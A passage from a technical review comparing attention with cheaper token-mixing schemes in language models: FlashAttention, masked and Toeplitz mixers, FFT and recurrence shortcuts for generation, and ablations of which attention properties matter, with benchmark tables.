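A transformer that uses FlashAttention doesn't have to store these tables at all. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, described the original version of the routine, which relies on a small amount of memory on the chip itself that is about ten times as fast as main memory. It works like this:

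1. Cut the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit on the chip.
2. Compute the scores for one block of queries and one block of keys.
3. Turn these scores into a partial average of the values, and keep two numbers for each query, the highest score so far and the sum of the exponentials so far.
4. Discard the scores, load the next block of keys, and use the two numbers to rescale the partial average as new scores come in.
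5. During the backward pass, compute the scores again from the queries and keys instead of loading them.

A softmax divides by a sum over the whole row, but the chip can access only part of the row at a time. The third step solves this problem, which is the main difficulty. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) identifies traffic to main memory as the main bottleneck in ordinary attention, and this method removes most of that traffic.

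Dao and colleagues measured a GPT-2 model with 1,024 tokens of context on an A100 card. Their method used 75.2 billion operations against 66.6 billion for standard attention, because it computes the attention scores twice. But it moved 4.4 GB to and from main memory instead of 40.3 GB, and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. Since the method with more operations was faster, Yu and colleagues' operation counts are a weak guide to speed.

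For a single attention layer with 8 heads, 2,048 tokens and a batch of 16 texts, standard attention in PyTorch needed 4,416 MB of memory and FlashAttention needed 418 MB. When the context doubles, FlashAttention's memory use doubles, while standard attention's quadruples. FlashAttention's running time still quadruples because it computes every attention score.

This would shrink the mixer's memory advantage at 2,048 tokens from 6.7 GB to roughly 1.2 GB. In Badger's transformer, the tables are the main thing that grows with the square of the context length. A curve with constant, linear and quadratic terms, drawn through the transformer's three measurements, attributes about 5.5 GB of its 10.1 GB at 2,048 tokens to the quadratic term. Without that term, the transformer would need about 4.6 GB, compared with the mixer's 3.4 GB.

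This estimate is crude, since such a curve always fits three points exactly. The measurements also seem inconsistent with the batch of 16 texts that Badger lists, because complete tables for 16 texts, 32 heads and 8 layers would fill 34 GB even at two bytes per entry. Either the batch was smaller or the software already avoided storing part of the tables.

The mixer should keep some memory advantage, because attention still needs a query, a key and a value where the mixer needs a single vector. But a threefold saving comes mostly from an attention implementation that transformers no longer need. The same software also affected which architecture reached the lower loss on Badger's two machines.

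### Generating one token at a time

During generation, a transformer caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, so it processes only the newest token at each step. Badger's program has no cache for the mixer, so it reruns the whole window through the network for every new token. Token mixing therefore takes on the order of $n^3d$ operations to generate $n$ tokens, compared with $n^2d$ for a transformer with a cache. Badger reports that the mixer is only slightly slower in practice because its constant factors are much smaller, but gives no timings. He left caching to future work on matrices with a special structure.

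In fact, a full triangular matrix can use a cache too. In the first layer, the output at position $i$ depends only on tokens 1 to $i$, and the weights in row $i$ are the same for every text. Channel mixing handles each position separately, so the second layer's input at position $i$ also depends only on tokens 1 to $i$. The same argument applies to every layer above it. Adding a token to the end of the text therefore changes nothing at the earlier positions in any layer. The program can store each layer's inputs $x_1, \dots, x_t$ and compute only one new output per layer:

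$$y_{t+1} = \sum_{j \le t+1} W_{t+1,j}\,x_j + b_{t+1}$$

Take the four vectors used earlier for "The water of Walden", which were $(1, 0)$, $(0, 2)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$. Suppose the next token is "Pond", with vector $(0, 1)$, and row 5 of the matrix contains the weights 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0. If the bias is zero, the new output is

$$y_5 = 0.3\,x_1 - 0.1\,x_2 + 0.2\,x_3 + 0.4\,x_4 + 1.0\,x_5 = (1.3,\ 1.4)$$

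This takes five multiplications per channel, and $y_1$ to $y_4$ don't change. With a 512-token window, generating a new token takes at most 512 multiplications per channel in each layer with caching, compared with 262,144 for a full pass.

The mixer then needs about as much computation and memory as the transformer. With $t$ tokens in the cache, attention compares the new query with $t$ keys and averages $t$ values, which takes about $2td$ operations for vectors of length $d$. The mixer averages $t$ stored vectors, which takes $td$. The transformer's cache holds a key and a value for each token, while the mixer's holds one vector. But the mixer's vectors are twice as long in the models that Badger compared, which cancels both savings. For 16 layers and 512 tokens, each cache holds 8.4 million numbers.

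Badger and Roland calculate that cached Toeplitz mixing takes the same order of computation, $nd$ per new token. Their argument uses only the last row of the matrix, so it applies to any causal matrix with fixed weights. They expect each token after the first to take about as much time and memory as it would in a transformer. Transformers can also shrink their caches by letting several heads share keys and values. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that this sharing also increases FlashAttention's savings.

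The mixer's cache also stops working when the text fills the window. To make room, the program has to drop the oldest token, which moves every other token to a different row with different weights. All the stored vectors above the first layer are then out of date, so the network has to process the whole window again. Dropping half the window at once would make these full passes less frequent, but it would leave the model with less earlier text to use.

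### Replacing the cache with a running sum

The mixer's cache has to keep every earlier vector because each row of a full matrix weights those vectors differently. Badger's Structured Recurrent Mixer, the later kind of mixer that he timed on the H100 cards, restricts the matrix so that one running total is enough. In half of its heads, the weights have the form $W_{ij} = a_i\lambda^{i-j}$, where $a_i$ is a learned number for each position and $\lambda$ is a learned decay rate between 0.9 and 1. The output is then

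$$y_i = a_i s_i + b_i, \qquad s_i = \lambda s_{i-1} + x_i$$

so the program only has to store $s$, and its size does not depend on the length of the text. In the other heads, the learned number belongs to the earlier token instead ($W_{ij} = \lambda^{i-j}a_j$), which also allows a running sum.

This makes generation much faster when a GPU generates many texts at once. On one V100, with contexts of 512 tokens, the restricted mixer generated 28,091 tokens per second and a transformer 2,908. At 4,096 tokens, the mixer still generated 27,445 per second, but the transformer only 634. Each model generated as many texts in parallel as fit in memory, up to 64,000 for the mixer and 400 for the transformer, so these speeds don't show how fast either model generates a single text.

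The restriction makes the predictions worse. After training on 13 billion tokens of FineWeb-edu with a 512-token context, the transformer had a loss of 2.57, the full masked mixer 2.63 and the restricted mixer 2.80. The restricted mixer's perplexity was therefore about 19% higher than the full mixer's and 25% higher than the transformer's. Badger argues that the restricted mixer can still be worth using when answers are easy to check, because one can generate many and keep a correct one.

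### Reading the prompt

Before generating text, a model processes the prompt (prefill). This is the same forward pass as in training, but without the need to keep intermediate results, so the mixer can save some arithmetic. For 1,024 tokens and vectors of 1,024 numbers, its token mixing takes 1.1 billion operations per layer and attention takes 6.4 billion. For much longer prompts, the ratio falls toward two because both operation counts then grow with the square of the length. If the mixer is twice as wide, the extra operations in its channel mixing cancel much or all of the saving. Badger did not time prefill for full mixing matrices.

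With very long prompts, the size of the weights is the obstacle. At 131,072 tokens and two bytes per number, the vectors of a prompt entering a layer take up 0.27 GB, while the nonzero half of the layer's mixing matrix takes up 17 GB. The card has to read that entire half to process a single prompt. Many users can share one stored copy of the matrix, but the arithmetic has to be done separately for each prompt. A full mixing matrix is therefore practical only when the context is not much longer than the vectors are wide, as in Badger's experiments.

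## Does letting the weights depend only on distance remove these costs?

Toeplitz mixing uses one weight for each distance between two tokens, while the masked mixer uses one for each pair of positions. This removes the storage problem and reduces the arithmetic for long texts. With some additions, it also lets a model process longer texts than it was trained on. Generation still takes about as much computation as in a transformer unless the model uses special methods, and Toeplitz models have not matched the loss of well-tuned transformers.

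### One weight per distance

A Toeplitz matrix has the same value all along each diagonal. A causal one for four tokens has only four weights, where $t_k$ is the weight on the token $k$ places back. With $t_0 = 1$, $t_1 = 0.5$, $t_2 = -0.2$ and $t_3 = 0.1$, it looks like this:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ -0.2 & 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & -0.2 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For "The water of Walden", with the vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,2)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$ from before, the last output is

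$$y_4 = 0.1\,x_1 - 0.2\,x_2 + 0.5\,x_3 + 1.0\,x_4 = (2.6,\ 1.1)$$

The previous token gets a weight of 0.5 in every row, so a phrase gets the same mixing weights wherever it starts, unlike in a masked mixer.

In general, the output at position $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_{k=0}^{i-1} t_k\,x_{i-k}$$

A layer whose weights depend only on distance is a convolution, like the layers of Dauphin and colleagues, but its window covers the whole context and it has one number per distance instead of one matrix per distance. For 512 tokens it needs 512 weights, while the triangular matrix of a masked mixer needs 131,328. At 131,072 tokens and two bytes per number, one layer's weights take up a quarter of a megabyte, compared with 17 GB for a triangular matrix.

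### Multiplying with Fourier transforms

Making the weights depend only on distance reduces their number, but computing the sum above directly for every position still takes about $n^2/2$ multiplications per channel. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) reduces this to the order of $n \log n$. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, and convolving two lists that wrap around at the ends is equivalent to multiplying their wave coefficients frequency by frequency.

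The wrapping is a problem for language. If the four-token example wrapped around, the first output would be $t_0x_1 + t_3x_2 + t_2x_3 + t_1x_4$, which includes three later tokens. The remedy is to add zeros. Qin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Toeplitz Neural Network for Sequence Modeling*, prove the general case by placing the $n \times n$ Toeplitz matrix inside a circulant matrix of twice the size, whose rows do wrap around. In the causal case it looks like this:

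$$\begin{pmatrix} T & S \\ S & T \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} Tx \\ Sx \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & t_3 & t_2 & t_1 \\ 0 & 0 & t_3 & t_2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & t_3 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The unwanted wrapped weights in $S$ only multiply the added zeros in the top half of the result, which is therefore exactly $Tx$. For each channel, the program does the following:

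1. Add $n$ zeros to the list of weights and to the channel's $n$ values.
2. Take the FFT of both lists.
3. Multiply them frequency by frequency.
4. Transform the product back and keep the first $n$ numbers.

At 131,072 tokens, this takes tens of millions of operations per channel instead of 8.6 billion multiplications.

The FFT saves no time in practice on short texts, because graphics cards are so fast at ordinary matrix multiplication. Crasmaru (2026), in *CNet*, timed the direct and FFT methods on an H100 card for a causal mixer that reduces to a convolution. Up to a length of 512, both took about 65 microseconds. At 4,096, the direct method took 252.5 microseconds and the FFT method 71.3. Badger and Roland likewise found that multiplying by the full matrix was slightly faster in their training runs, which used at most 1,024 tokens, and that the FFT was faster only on longer texts.

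### The Toeplitz Neural Network

The Toeplitz Neural Network (TNN) of Qin and colleagues computes the weights $t_k$ with a small feedforward network instead of storing them. This network takes the distance $k$ as input and produces one weight for each channel. In the language model, the small network has six layers of 64 units, and its size does not depend on the length of the text. Learning each weight directly gave a worse validation perplexity on WikiText-103, 26.45 instead of 23.98.

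The TNN also multiplies each weight by $\lambda^k$, with $\lambda = 0.99$, so that more distant tokens have less influence. This factor halves roughly every 69 tokens and is 0.006 at a distance of 512.

Like gMLP, the TNN uses gating. Each block multiplies the Toeplitz-mixed signal, element by element, by another signal computed from the same tokens, and then applies a gated feedforward layer.

Qin and colleagues compared the TNN with twelve other models on WikiText-103. All of them have between 42 and 49 million parameters:

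| Model | Token mixing | Parameters | Perplexity, validation | Perplexity, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Attention | 44.65M | 24.40 | 24.78 |
| Transformer-LS | Cheaper attention | 47.89M | 23.56 | 24.05 |
| FLASH | Cheaper attention | 42.17M | 25.92 | 26.70 |
| cosFormer | Cheaper attention | 44.65M | 26.53 | 27.06 |
| 1+elu | Cheaper attention | 44.65M | 27.44 | 28.05 |
| Performer | Cheaper attention | 44.65M | 62.50 | 63.16 |
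| gMLP | Learned matrix and gate | 47.83M | 28.08 | 29.13 |
| Synthesizer, dense | Weights from the receiving token | 46.75M | 31.31 | 32.43 |
| Synthesizer, random | Learned, same for every text | 44.65M | 33.68 | 34.78 |
| GSS | State-space model | 43.84M | 29.61 | 30.74 |
| S4 | State-space model | 45.69M | 38.34 | 39.66 |
| DSS | State-space model | 45.73M | 39.39 | 41.07 |
| TNN | Toeplitz matrix and gate | 48.68M | 23.98 | 24.67 |

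On the test set, the TNN matches the plain transformer and is 0.17 nats better than gMLP, the next-best model with fixed mixing weights. The random Synthesizer is 0.34 nats worse than the transformer, though it was only 0.06 worse on the isolated sentences of Billion Word. This fits the earlier pattern, where fixed weights look much better on short text.

The table's results for the state-space models are less reliable than they look. An appendix to the same paper swaps the test results of S4 and GSS and lists FLASH at 24.69 instead of 26.70.

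All the models also trained for 50,000 steps on 512-token texts, with the same batch size and learning rate. Only weight decay, a penalty on large weights, differed, at 0.2 for the TNN and 0.1 for the others. Using the same settings for every model favors whichever one they happen to suit. Badger's transformer, for example, went from losing to winning when he changed its number of heads.

The transformer also improves with ALiBi, a small change that penalizes attention scores more as distance grows. The appendix reports a test perplexity of 24.15 for this version. The TNN therefore matched an ordinary small transformer but did worse than one that handles position better. These perplexities are for pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so they are not comparable with the word-level results of Dauphin or Baevski and Auli on the same articles.

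On GLUE, a set of sentence-classification tasks, the TNN shared earlier fixed-weight models' weakness at comparing two pieces of text. Qin and colleagues first trained two-sided versions of the models to predict hidden words, then fine-tuned them on the GLUE tasks. On single sentences, the TNN did at least as well as the transformer, scoring 90.6% against 90.3% on SST-2, the film-review task, and 49.9 against 38.6 on CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. It scored lower than the transformer on three of the four tasks that compare two pieces of text, including MNLI, where it got 76.7% against 79.4%.

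### Texts longer than those in training

A masked mixer has no weights for positions beyond its training length. A TNN can always produce more, because its small network accepts any distance. Whether the new weights are any good is another matter. Qin and colleagues trained models on 512 tokens and then tested them on texts of up to 14,336:

| Model | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 14,336 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
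| TNN | 24.67 | 24.05 | 23.46 |
| Transformer with ALiBi | 24.15 | 22.98 | 21.99 |
| Transformer | 24.78 | 62.35 | 486.86 |
| Synthesizer, random | 34.78 | 184.57 | 861.72 |
| gMLP | 29.13 | about $10^{13}$ | about $10^{23}$ |

The decay term is essential for this. Without it, the TNN's average perplexity over all test lengths was 673 instead of 23.7, probably because the small network produced useless weights for distances absent from training. A weaker decay ($\lambda = 0.999$) gave an average of 24.6, and a stronger one ($\lambda = 0.9$) gave 25.2.

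The decay works by making the model nearly ignore distant text. At $\lambda = 0.99$, a token 1,000 places back keeps 0.004% of its weight. The TNN's steady perplexity is therefore good evidence that long inputs don't make its predictions worse, but not that it uses the distant text. The small improvement with length (0.05 nats) may come from having a smaller share of tokens near the start of a text, where every model has little context to predict from. ALiBi improved by almost twice as much.

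### The Toeplitz MLP Mixer

The TNN's gate and generated weights make it hard to tell how well plain Toeplitz mixing works. Badger and Roland's Toeplitz MLP Mixer, from May 2026, is a much simpler model, a masked mixer with a Toeplitz matrix in place of the full triangular one. It learns each weight directly, with no gate or decay term. It also learns a bias for each position, so it still depends partly on a token's absolute position.

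In its simplest form, a layer has 512 mixing weights for a 512-token context, and all channels share them. A 16-layer model has 8,192 mixing weights, out of tens or hundreds of millions of parameters. The multi-head version has four Toeplitz matrices per layer. One learned matrix recombines the channels before the layer divides them among the heads, and another recombines them afterwards.

Although these weights are small, training was much less efficient when Badger and Roland left them at their random starting values, with or without heads. Four heads improved the loss even after allowing for the slower steps, but more than four made it worse. Two Toeplitz layers with a nonlinear function between them, as in the original MLP-Mixer, were slower and less efficient than one.

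Most runs took 200,000 steps on FineWeb-edu, the educational web text that Badger used for his masked mixers. The models had between 20 and 300 million parameters and trained on 13 billion tokens with a 512-token context or 26 billion with 1,024. Badger and Roland matched the models by compute and memory, and compared the Toeplitz mixer with two groups of rivals:

- Transformers and masked mixers, whose cost grows with the square of the context length, both reached a lower loss than the Toeplitz mixer.
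- Hyena, which combines long convolutions with gates, and Mamba-2, a state-space model whose updates depend on the current token, both reached a higher loss.

The Toeplitz mixer also beat transformers whose layers could attend only to a window of recent tokens, even when the window was half the context. The comparison leaves out linear attention, an approximation of attention that needs less compute, because its losses became infinite early in training.

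Much of the mixer's efficiency comes from how little it has to keep in memory during training. Badger and Roland measured training speed on two H100 cards, with 512-token texts in batches of 128 and vectors of 1,024 numbers:

| Model | Steps per second | Memory per card |
|---|---|---|
| Toeplitz mixer, no heads | 5.25 | 22.7 GB |
| Toeplitz mixer, four heads | 4.85 | 28.3 GB |
| Hyena | 2.47 | 42.8 GB |
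| Mamba-2 | 1.90 | 63.3 GB |

At equal width, the four-headed Toeplitz mixer is about twice as fast as Hyena and 2.5 times as fast as Mamba-2, so it can be much wider with the same compute. A Hyena model of width 512 ran at 4.56 steps per second, close to the speed of a Toeplitz mixer of width 1,024. The lower loss at equal compute therefore comes from the whole model, including its much wider feedforward layers, and not necessarily from better token mixing. The Fourier method does not contribute, because it brings no net speedup at these lengths.

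### Copying and benchmarks

Badger and Roland argue that Toeplitz mixers keep more information about their input than Hyena and Mamba-2. They trained a decoder to rebuild a text from a model's final vector at the last token, and the decoder did better with vectors from Toeplitz mixers.

They also tested copying directly. Each training example was a 512-token passage of web text repeated once with no marker between the copies, and models were scored on how accurately they predicted the second copy. Mamba-2 learned this poorly, and Hyena needed far fewer examples. The Toeplitz mixer came close to the transformer, and its version without heads learned faster than any other model. A Toeplitz mixer with vectors one thirty-second as wide as Hyena's learned about as efficiently.

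This task suits a Toeplitz matrix unusually well. While a model reads the second copy, the token it must predict always appears 511 places back, so a single large weight, $t_{511}$, is enough. A model with fixed weights has a much harder time finding an item whose distance varies from text to text.

The benchmark results bear this out. The table shows scores without any worked examples in the prompt:

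| Benchmark | Transformer | Hyena | Toeplitz mixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, exact answers | – | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0, exact, answerable questions | 5.1 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | – | 36.3 | 40.9 |
| SWDE, extracting facts from web pages | 21.1 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| LongBench, few-shot learning | 4.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| LongBench, questions about documents | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| LongBench, summarization | 7.0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
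| LongBench, information retrieval | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 12.2 | 7.8 | 8.7 |
| xWinoGrad, what a pronoun refers to | 57.7 | 56.3 | 57.6 |
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 49.3 | 49.6 | 49.7 |
| GLUE | 40.3 | 41.9 | 42.7 |
| HellaSwag, sensible continuations | 29.6 | 28.6 | 28.7 |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 23.6 | 7.2 | 4.0 |

The mixer scores close to the transformer on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Each HellaSwag question has four possible endings, so guessing scores 25%, and all three models score only slightly higher.

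The mixer is far behind on tests where the transformer clearly learned something. It scored 3.7 on SWDE against the transformer's 21.1, and 4.0 on LAMBADA against 23.6. LAMBADA requires the longer context, although Badger and Roland group it with the general tests that don't need precise handling of the input. Sun and Iyyer's fixed-window network also collapsed on LAMBADA.

The mixer compares more favorably with Hyena. The mixer scored higher on most of the retrieval and in-context tests, but often by a few tenths of a point, and it scored lower on LAMBADA. This Hyena model also reached a slightly lower loss than the mixer with equivalent training data and compute. The mixer's advantage in training efficiency may therefore be small enough to depend on the configuration.

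### What the trained weights look like

Models trained to predict the next token give nearby tokens much larger weights than distant ones. Toeplitz mixers that Badger and Roland trained to preserve their input don't show this recency bias, so it comes from the task, not the architecture. Hyena has a recency bias built in, which they suspect helps it learn to predict text quickly but makes it worse at retaining the input.

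Many layers also resemble a shift by one token, passing on mostly what the previous position held. To detect this, Badger and Roland turned each layer's weights into a curve in the complex plane,

$$f(z) = \sum_k t_k\,z^{-k}$$

where $z$ travels once around the unit circle, and counted how often the curve winds around zero. With weights $t_0 = 1$ and $t_1 = 0.5$, the curve is a circle of radius 0.5 around 1, which never encloses zero, so the count is 0. With $t_0 = 0.1$ and $t_1 = 1$, it is a circle of radius 1 around 0.1, which encloses zero once. The direction of travel makes the count −1, the same as for a pure one-step shift.

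In a next-token model of width 1,024, seven of the 16 layers had a count of −1, eight had 0 and one had −14. The weights near the diagonal also look like a one-step shift. Badger and Roland infer that each layer typically moves information back by one or a few places, so deeper models should retain more of their input. That is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the depth. The count is also a poor measure of retention in general, since untrained layers had counts around −500 and layers trained to copy had counts between −399 and −471.

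### Why generation stays expensive

The Fourier method needs all of its inputs at once. They are available in training and when the model reads a prompt. During generation, the next input doesn't exist until the model has produced the current output, so the program uses the direct sum over cached vectors instead, which takes about as much computation as a transformer's cached attention.

Massaroli, Poli and colleagues (2023), in *Laughing Hyena Distillery*, give the order of the total cost per channel for a prompt of $T$ tokens followed by $K$ generated ones:

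- A convolution takes $T \log T + TK + K^2$.
- Attention takes $T^2 + TK + K^2$.

The convolution and attention differ only in the prompt term. With a prompt of 8,192 tokens and an answer of 512, that term is about 0.1 million for the convolution and 67 million for attention, while the remaining terms add up to 4.5 million for each. So a Toeplitz mixer should produce its first token much sooner than attention after a long prompt, but later tokens no faster.

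Toeplitz weights do solve one problem with the masked mixer's cache, which stops working when the text fills the window. Dropping the oldest token leaves the distances between the others unchanged, so the cached vectors remain usable. The position-dependent biases in Badger and Roland's design would still interfere with this reuse, but a model could omit them.

### Exact shortcuts for generation

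When the weights depend only on distance, a token's contribution to every future output can be computed as soon as its vector is known. Attention doesn't allow this, because the contribution also depends on the receiving token's query, which doesn't exist yet. In *Flash Inference*, Oncescu, Purandare and colleagues (2024) call this property of convolutions "query-independent".

Their method computes these future contributions in blocks, which makes the FFT usable again. It starts as follows:

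1. After token 1, add its contribution to output 2.
2. After token 2, add the contributions of tokens 1 and 2 to outputs 3 and 4.
3. After token 3, add its contribution to output 4.
4. After token 4, add the contributions of tokens 1 to 4 to outputs 5 to 8.

Each block's size is the largest power of two that divides the current position, and each output also adds its own token's contribution when that token arrives. Generating $L$ tokens this way takes on the order of $L \log^2 L$ operations per channel instead of $L^2$ and gives exactly the same results. About 94% of the tokens use a block of eight or smaller, so most steps are quick and a few take noticeably longer.

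The practical gain is modest. On a Hyena model, Oncescu and colleagues made token mixing up to 50 times as fast, but the whole model ran only 1.6 times as fast because feedforward layers and other overhead then took up most of the time.

*FutureFill* (Agarwal, Chen and colleagues, 2024) independently arrived at nearly the same algorithm and also tested a simpler version. The simpler version uses one FFT to compute the effect of all past tokens on the next stretch of outputs, generates that stretch with direct sums, and then repeats. For 65,536 tokens, the best stretch length is 1,024 in theory, and the timings agreed. A purely convolutional model with about 670 million parameters ran 1.7 times as fast as with ordinary caching when generating 126,976 tokens, and twice as fast when generating 16,384 tokens after a prompt of 32,768.

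This approach also shrinks the cache. After reading the prompt, the program can compute the prompt's total contribution to each of the next $K$ outputs and then discard the prompt. The cache holds numbers for $K$ positions however long the prompt was, while a transformer has to keep keys and values for the whole prompt. The cache would shrink most for short answers to questions about long documents.

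Badger and Roland list the quadratic compute needed for generation as a limitation of their model, but both methods apply to any convolution with fixed weights, including theirs. The methods would save little at the context lengths Badger and Roland trained on, since the measured gains are for tens of thousands of tokens.

### Turning the weights into a recurrence

Generation would be much cheaper with a running summary of fixed size, like the one in Badger's Structured Recurrent Mixer. A list of weights allows this if it is a sum of a few terms that each shrink or rotate by a constant factor per step:

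$$t_k = \sum_{n=1}^{h} R_n \lambda_n^{k}$$

Each term needs only one running total, $s_n \leftarrow \lambda_n s_n + x$, so the computation per token depends on $h$, not on the length of the text. The $\lambda_n$ can be complex, which makes the weights oscillate.

Massaroli and colleagues train a Hyena model in the usual way and then fit such a sum to each of its convolutions. At 1.3 billion parameters, the converted model generated ten times as many tokens per second as a comparable transformer and 1.5 times as many as the original Hyena model, with no loss in quality. Each model generated 256 tokens after a 512-token prompt, at its best batch size. Oncescu and colleagues object that a model that can be converted this way without losing quality was already, in effect, a small state-space model, so there is little reason to train a more general one.

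*Accelerating Toeplitz Neural Network with Constant-time Inference Complexity* (Qin and Zhong, 2023) avoids the approximation by using about as many terms as there are weights. Choosing evenly spaced points on the unit circle for the $\lambda_n$ turns the fitting problem into a single Fourier transform, which needs no training. For a TNN trained on 512-token texts, 768 terms matched the original's average perplexity on longer texts (23.72), while 512 terms gave 24.36.

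The work per token is then constant, but with 768 running totals per channel it is more than a cache would need for 512 earlier tokens, so the method saves work only on longer texts. Qin and Zhong measured generation several times to tens of times as fast as with caching or repeated FFTs, but every model they timed had only two layers, vectors of only 64 numbers, or both.

The remaining option is to allow only weights that a running total can compute. *ResonatorLM* (Chaudhury, 2026) gives each head the weights $e^{-\alpha k}\cos(\omega k + \phi)$ at distance $k$, a fading oscillation with three learned numbers, and adds a gate. Training uses the FFT, and generation uses a running total. Compared with an optimized transformer, generation was slower after 2,048 tokens (0.63 milliseconds per token against 0.25), faster after 8,192 (0.65 against 0.94) and 6.5 times as fast after 32,768.

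Chaudhury also reports that ResonatorLM predicted text better than the transformer. When both models had 6 million parameters and predicted WikiText-2 one character at a time, ResonatorLM had a perplexity of 3.76 and the transformer 4.62. But the transformer was poorly tuned. With a different learning rate and no dropout, its perplexity fell to 4.06 and ResonatorLM's fell to 3.72, which cut the gap from 0.20 nats to 0.09. The transformer also got much worse with more context, reaching a perplexity of 11.0 at 1,024 characters, which suggests a problem with its training. Badger found that a similar restriction made the masked mixer's predictions clearly worse, and that test is better evidence of the restriction's effect because it used far more text.

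## Which part of attention can a language model not do without?

Mixer and Toeplitz models usually differ from transformers in width, gating and training settings as well as in token mixing, so a gap in loss doesn't show which missing property of attention caused it. Xue and colleagues separated the causes by changing one property of attention at a time while keeping the rest of the network the same. Two other groups fixed the attention weights, one from the start of training and the other halfway through.

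### Removing one property at a time

The models of Xue and colleagues follow the design of Qwen2.5, an open transformer, with 24 layers and about 500 million parameters. Each trained on up to 15 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of mostly English text, in passages of 2,048 tokens. The team kept the parameter counts equal and replaced attention in every layer with one of these:

- No token mixing: only a gated feedforward layer.
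- Fixed patterns: queries and keys come from random vectors or from one stored passage.
- Raw word vectors: queries and keys come from the current text, but from the word vectors that enter the first layer and not from the output of the layer below.
- Approximate attention: the first three terms of a Taylor series, $e^x \approx 1 + x + x^2/2$, replace the exponential in the softmax. The layer can then keep running sums over earlier tokens instead of comparing each query with every key.

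The model learns the fixed mixing matrix of the "random" pattern, because the random vectors pass through the network's own layers and the query and key matrices are still trainable.

| Token mixing | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Average of seven multiple-choice tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 38.1 | 22.9% | 51.9% |
| Approximate attention | 47.9 | 18.5% | 50.2% |
| Weights from raw word vectors | 79.9 | 3.3% | 49.4% |
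| Fixed pattern, from a stored passage | 79.1 | 1.4% | 50.0% |
| Fixed pattern, from random vectors | 84.8 | 1.3% | 48.0% |
| None | 993.5 | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| Random guessing | | 0.0% | 39.9% |

Token mixing of some kind is clearly essential. Without it, perplexity was 993.5 however much context the model had.

Fixed patterns recover most of that loss, but perplexity is still more than twice the standard model's. They also fail almost completely on LAMBADA's last-word test, as Toeplitz mixers did. The exact form of the softmax matters much less, since approximate attention kept four fifths of the LAMBADA accuracy.

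Mixing weights computed from raw word vectors depend on the text, but perplexity was no better with them than with a fixed pattern, and LAMBADA accuracy was only two points higher. A key built from a raw word vector identifies the word at that position but doesn't contain information about the words before it. The layer can therefore find an earlier "Walden", but not the word that came after it. To be useful for this, the weights have to come from vectors that already contain some context.

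Xue and colleagues also tested a variant that multiplies each token's query by its own key, so a token gets the same score whichever later token is attending to it. At 500 million parameters it failed to train and scored at chance on the multiple-choice tests. Some attention scores in its last layers exceeded 1,000, which makes a softmax put nearly all its weight on a few tokens. A 1.7-billion-parameter version trained properly because its base model, Qwen3, normalizes queries and keys. It reached 8.1% on LAMBADA, compared with 3.8% for the random fixed pattern and 28.9% for standard attention. The smaller version's failure is therefore evidence of unstable training more than of limits on what the mechanism can express.

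### The gap grows with context

Fixed patterns fall further behind standard attention as the context gets longer. With 128 tokens of context, the random-vector model had a perplexity of 107.1 on WikiText and the standard model had 69.9, a ratio of 1.5. With 2,048 tokens, the ratio was 2.2. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens lowered the standard model's perplexity by 9% and the fixed-pattern model's by 2%.

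These gaps are much larger than the ones Badger measured between masked mixers and transformers. At 512 tokens, Badger's mixer had about 5% higher perplexity, while the random-vector model of Xue and colleagues had 87% higher perplexity. There are several plausible reasons:

- Badger matched compute, not parameter counts, so his mixer could be wider.
- The fixed patterns go through a softmax, which made Badger's mixer much worse, though perhaps partly because of how he applied the mask.
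- WikiText is not the text these models trained on.

The experiment is good evidence about which property matters, but it probably overstates how badly a well-designed fixed-weight model has to do.

### What each score hides

The multiple-choice average is a poor measure of how much fixed patterns hurt a model, because the standard transformer had hardly learned several of the tests, and a weaker model could score about as well on them. Models with fixed patterns averaged 48.0% to 50.0%, against 51.9% for the standard transformer and 39.9% for guessing. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard transformer got 56.6%, while always giving the more common answer gets 62.2%. On RTE it got 53.1%, against 52.7% for always giving the more common answer, and on HellaSwag it got 28.3%, against 25% for guessing.

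On SciQ, a set of four-option science questions that the transformer had learned to answer, standard attention scored 60.2%, the stored-passage pattern 51.2% and the random-vector pattern 46.4%. At 1.7 billion parameters, standard attention scored 67.3% on SciQ and random fixed patterns 56.3%, but their averages over all seven tests differed by only three points.

The same problem affects other work on simplified attention. *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?* (2026) compares 1.2-billion-parameter models and finds that using the same vectors as keys and values raises perplexity by 2.48% but lowers average accuracy on five tests by only 0.41 points, from 36.40% to 35.99%. Guessing would score about 35% on those tests, so neither model was far above chance and the comparison could hardly have shown a loss, though the paper treats the small drop as a sign that the simplification does little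 harm in practice. *Keyless Attention* (2026) likewise reports slightly higher average accuracy (0.359 against 0.355) for a model with 4% higher perplexity.

A model can have a respectable average perplexity even if it can't find anything in its context, as Sun and Iyyer's fixed-window network showed. LAMBADA accuracy tests that ability, but it counts only exact answers and is near zero for every weak model, so it can't rank them. The two fixed patterns score 1.3% and 1.4%, but their perplexities on LAMBADA are about 6,400 and 19,600, compared with 134 for standard attention.

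### Random weights that never train

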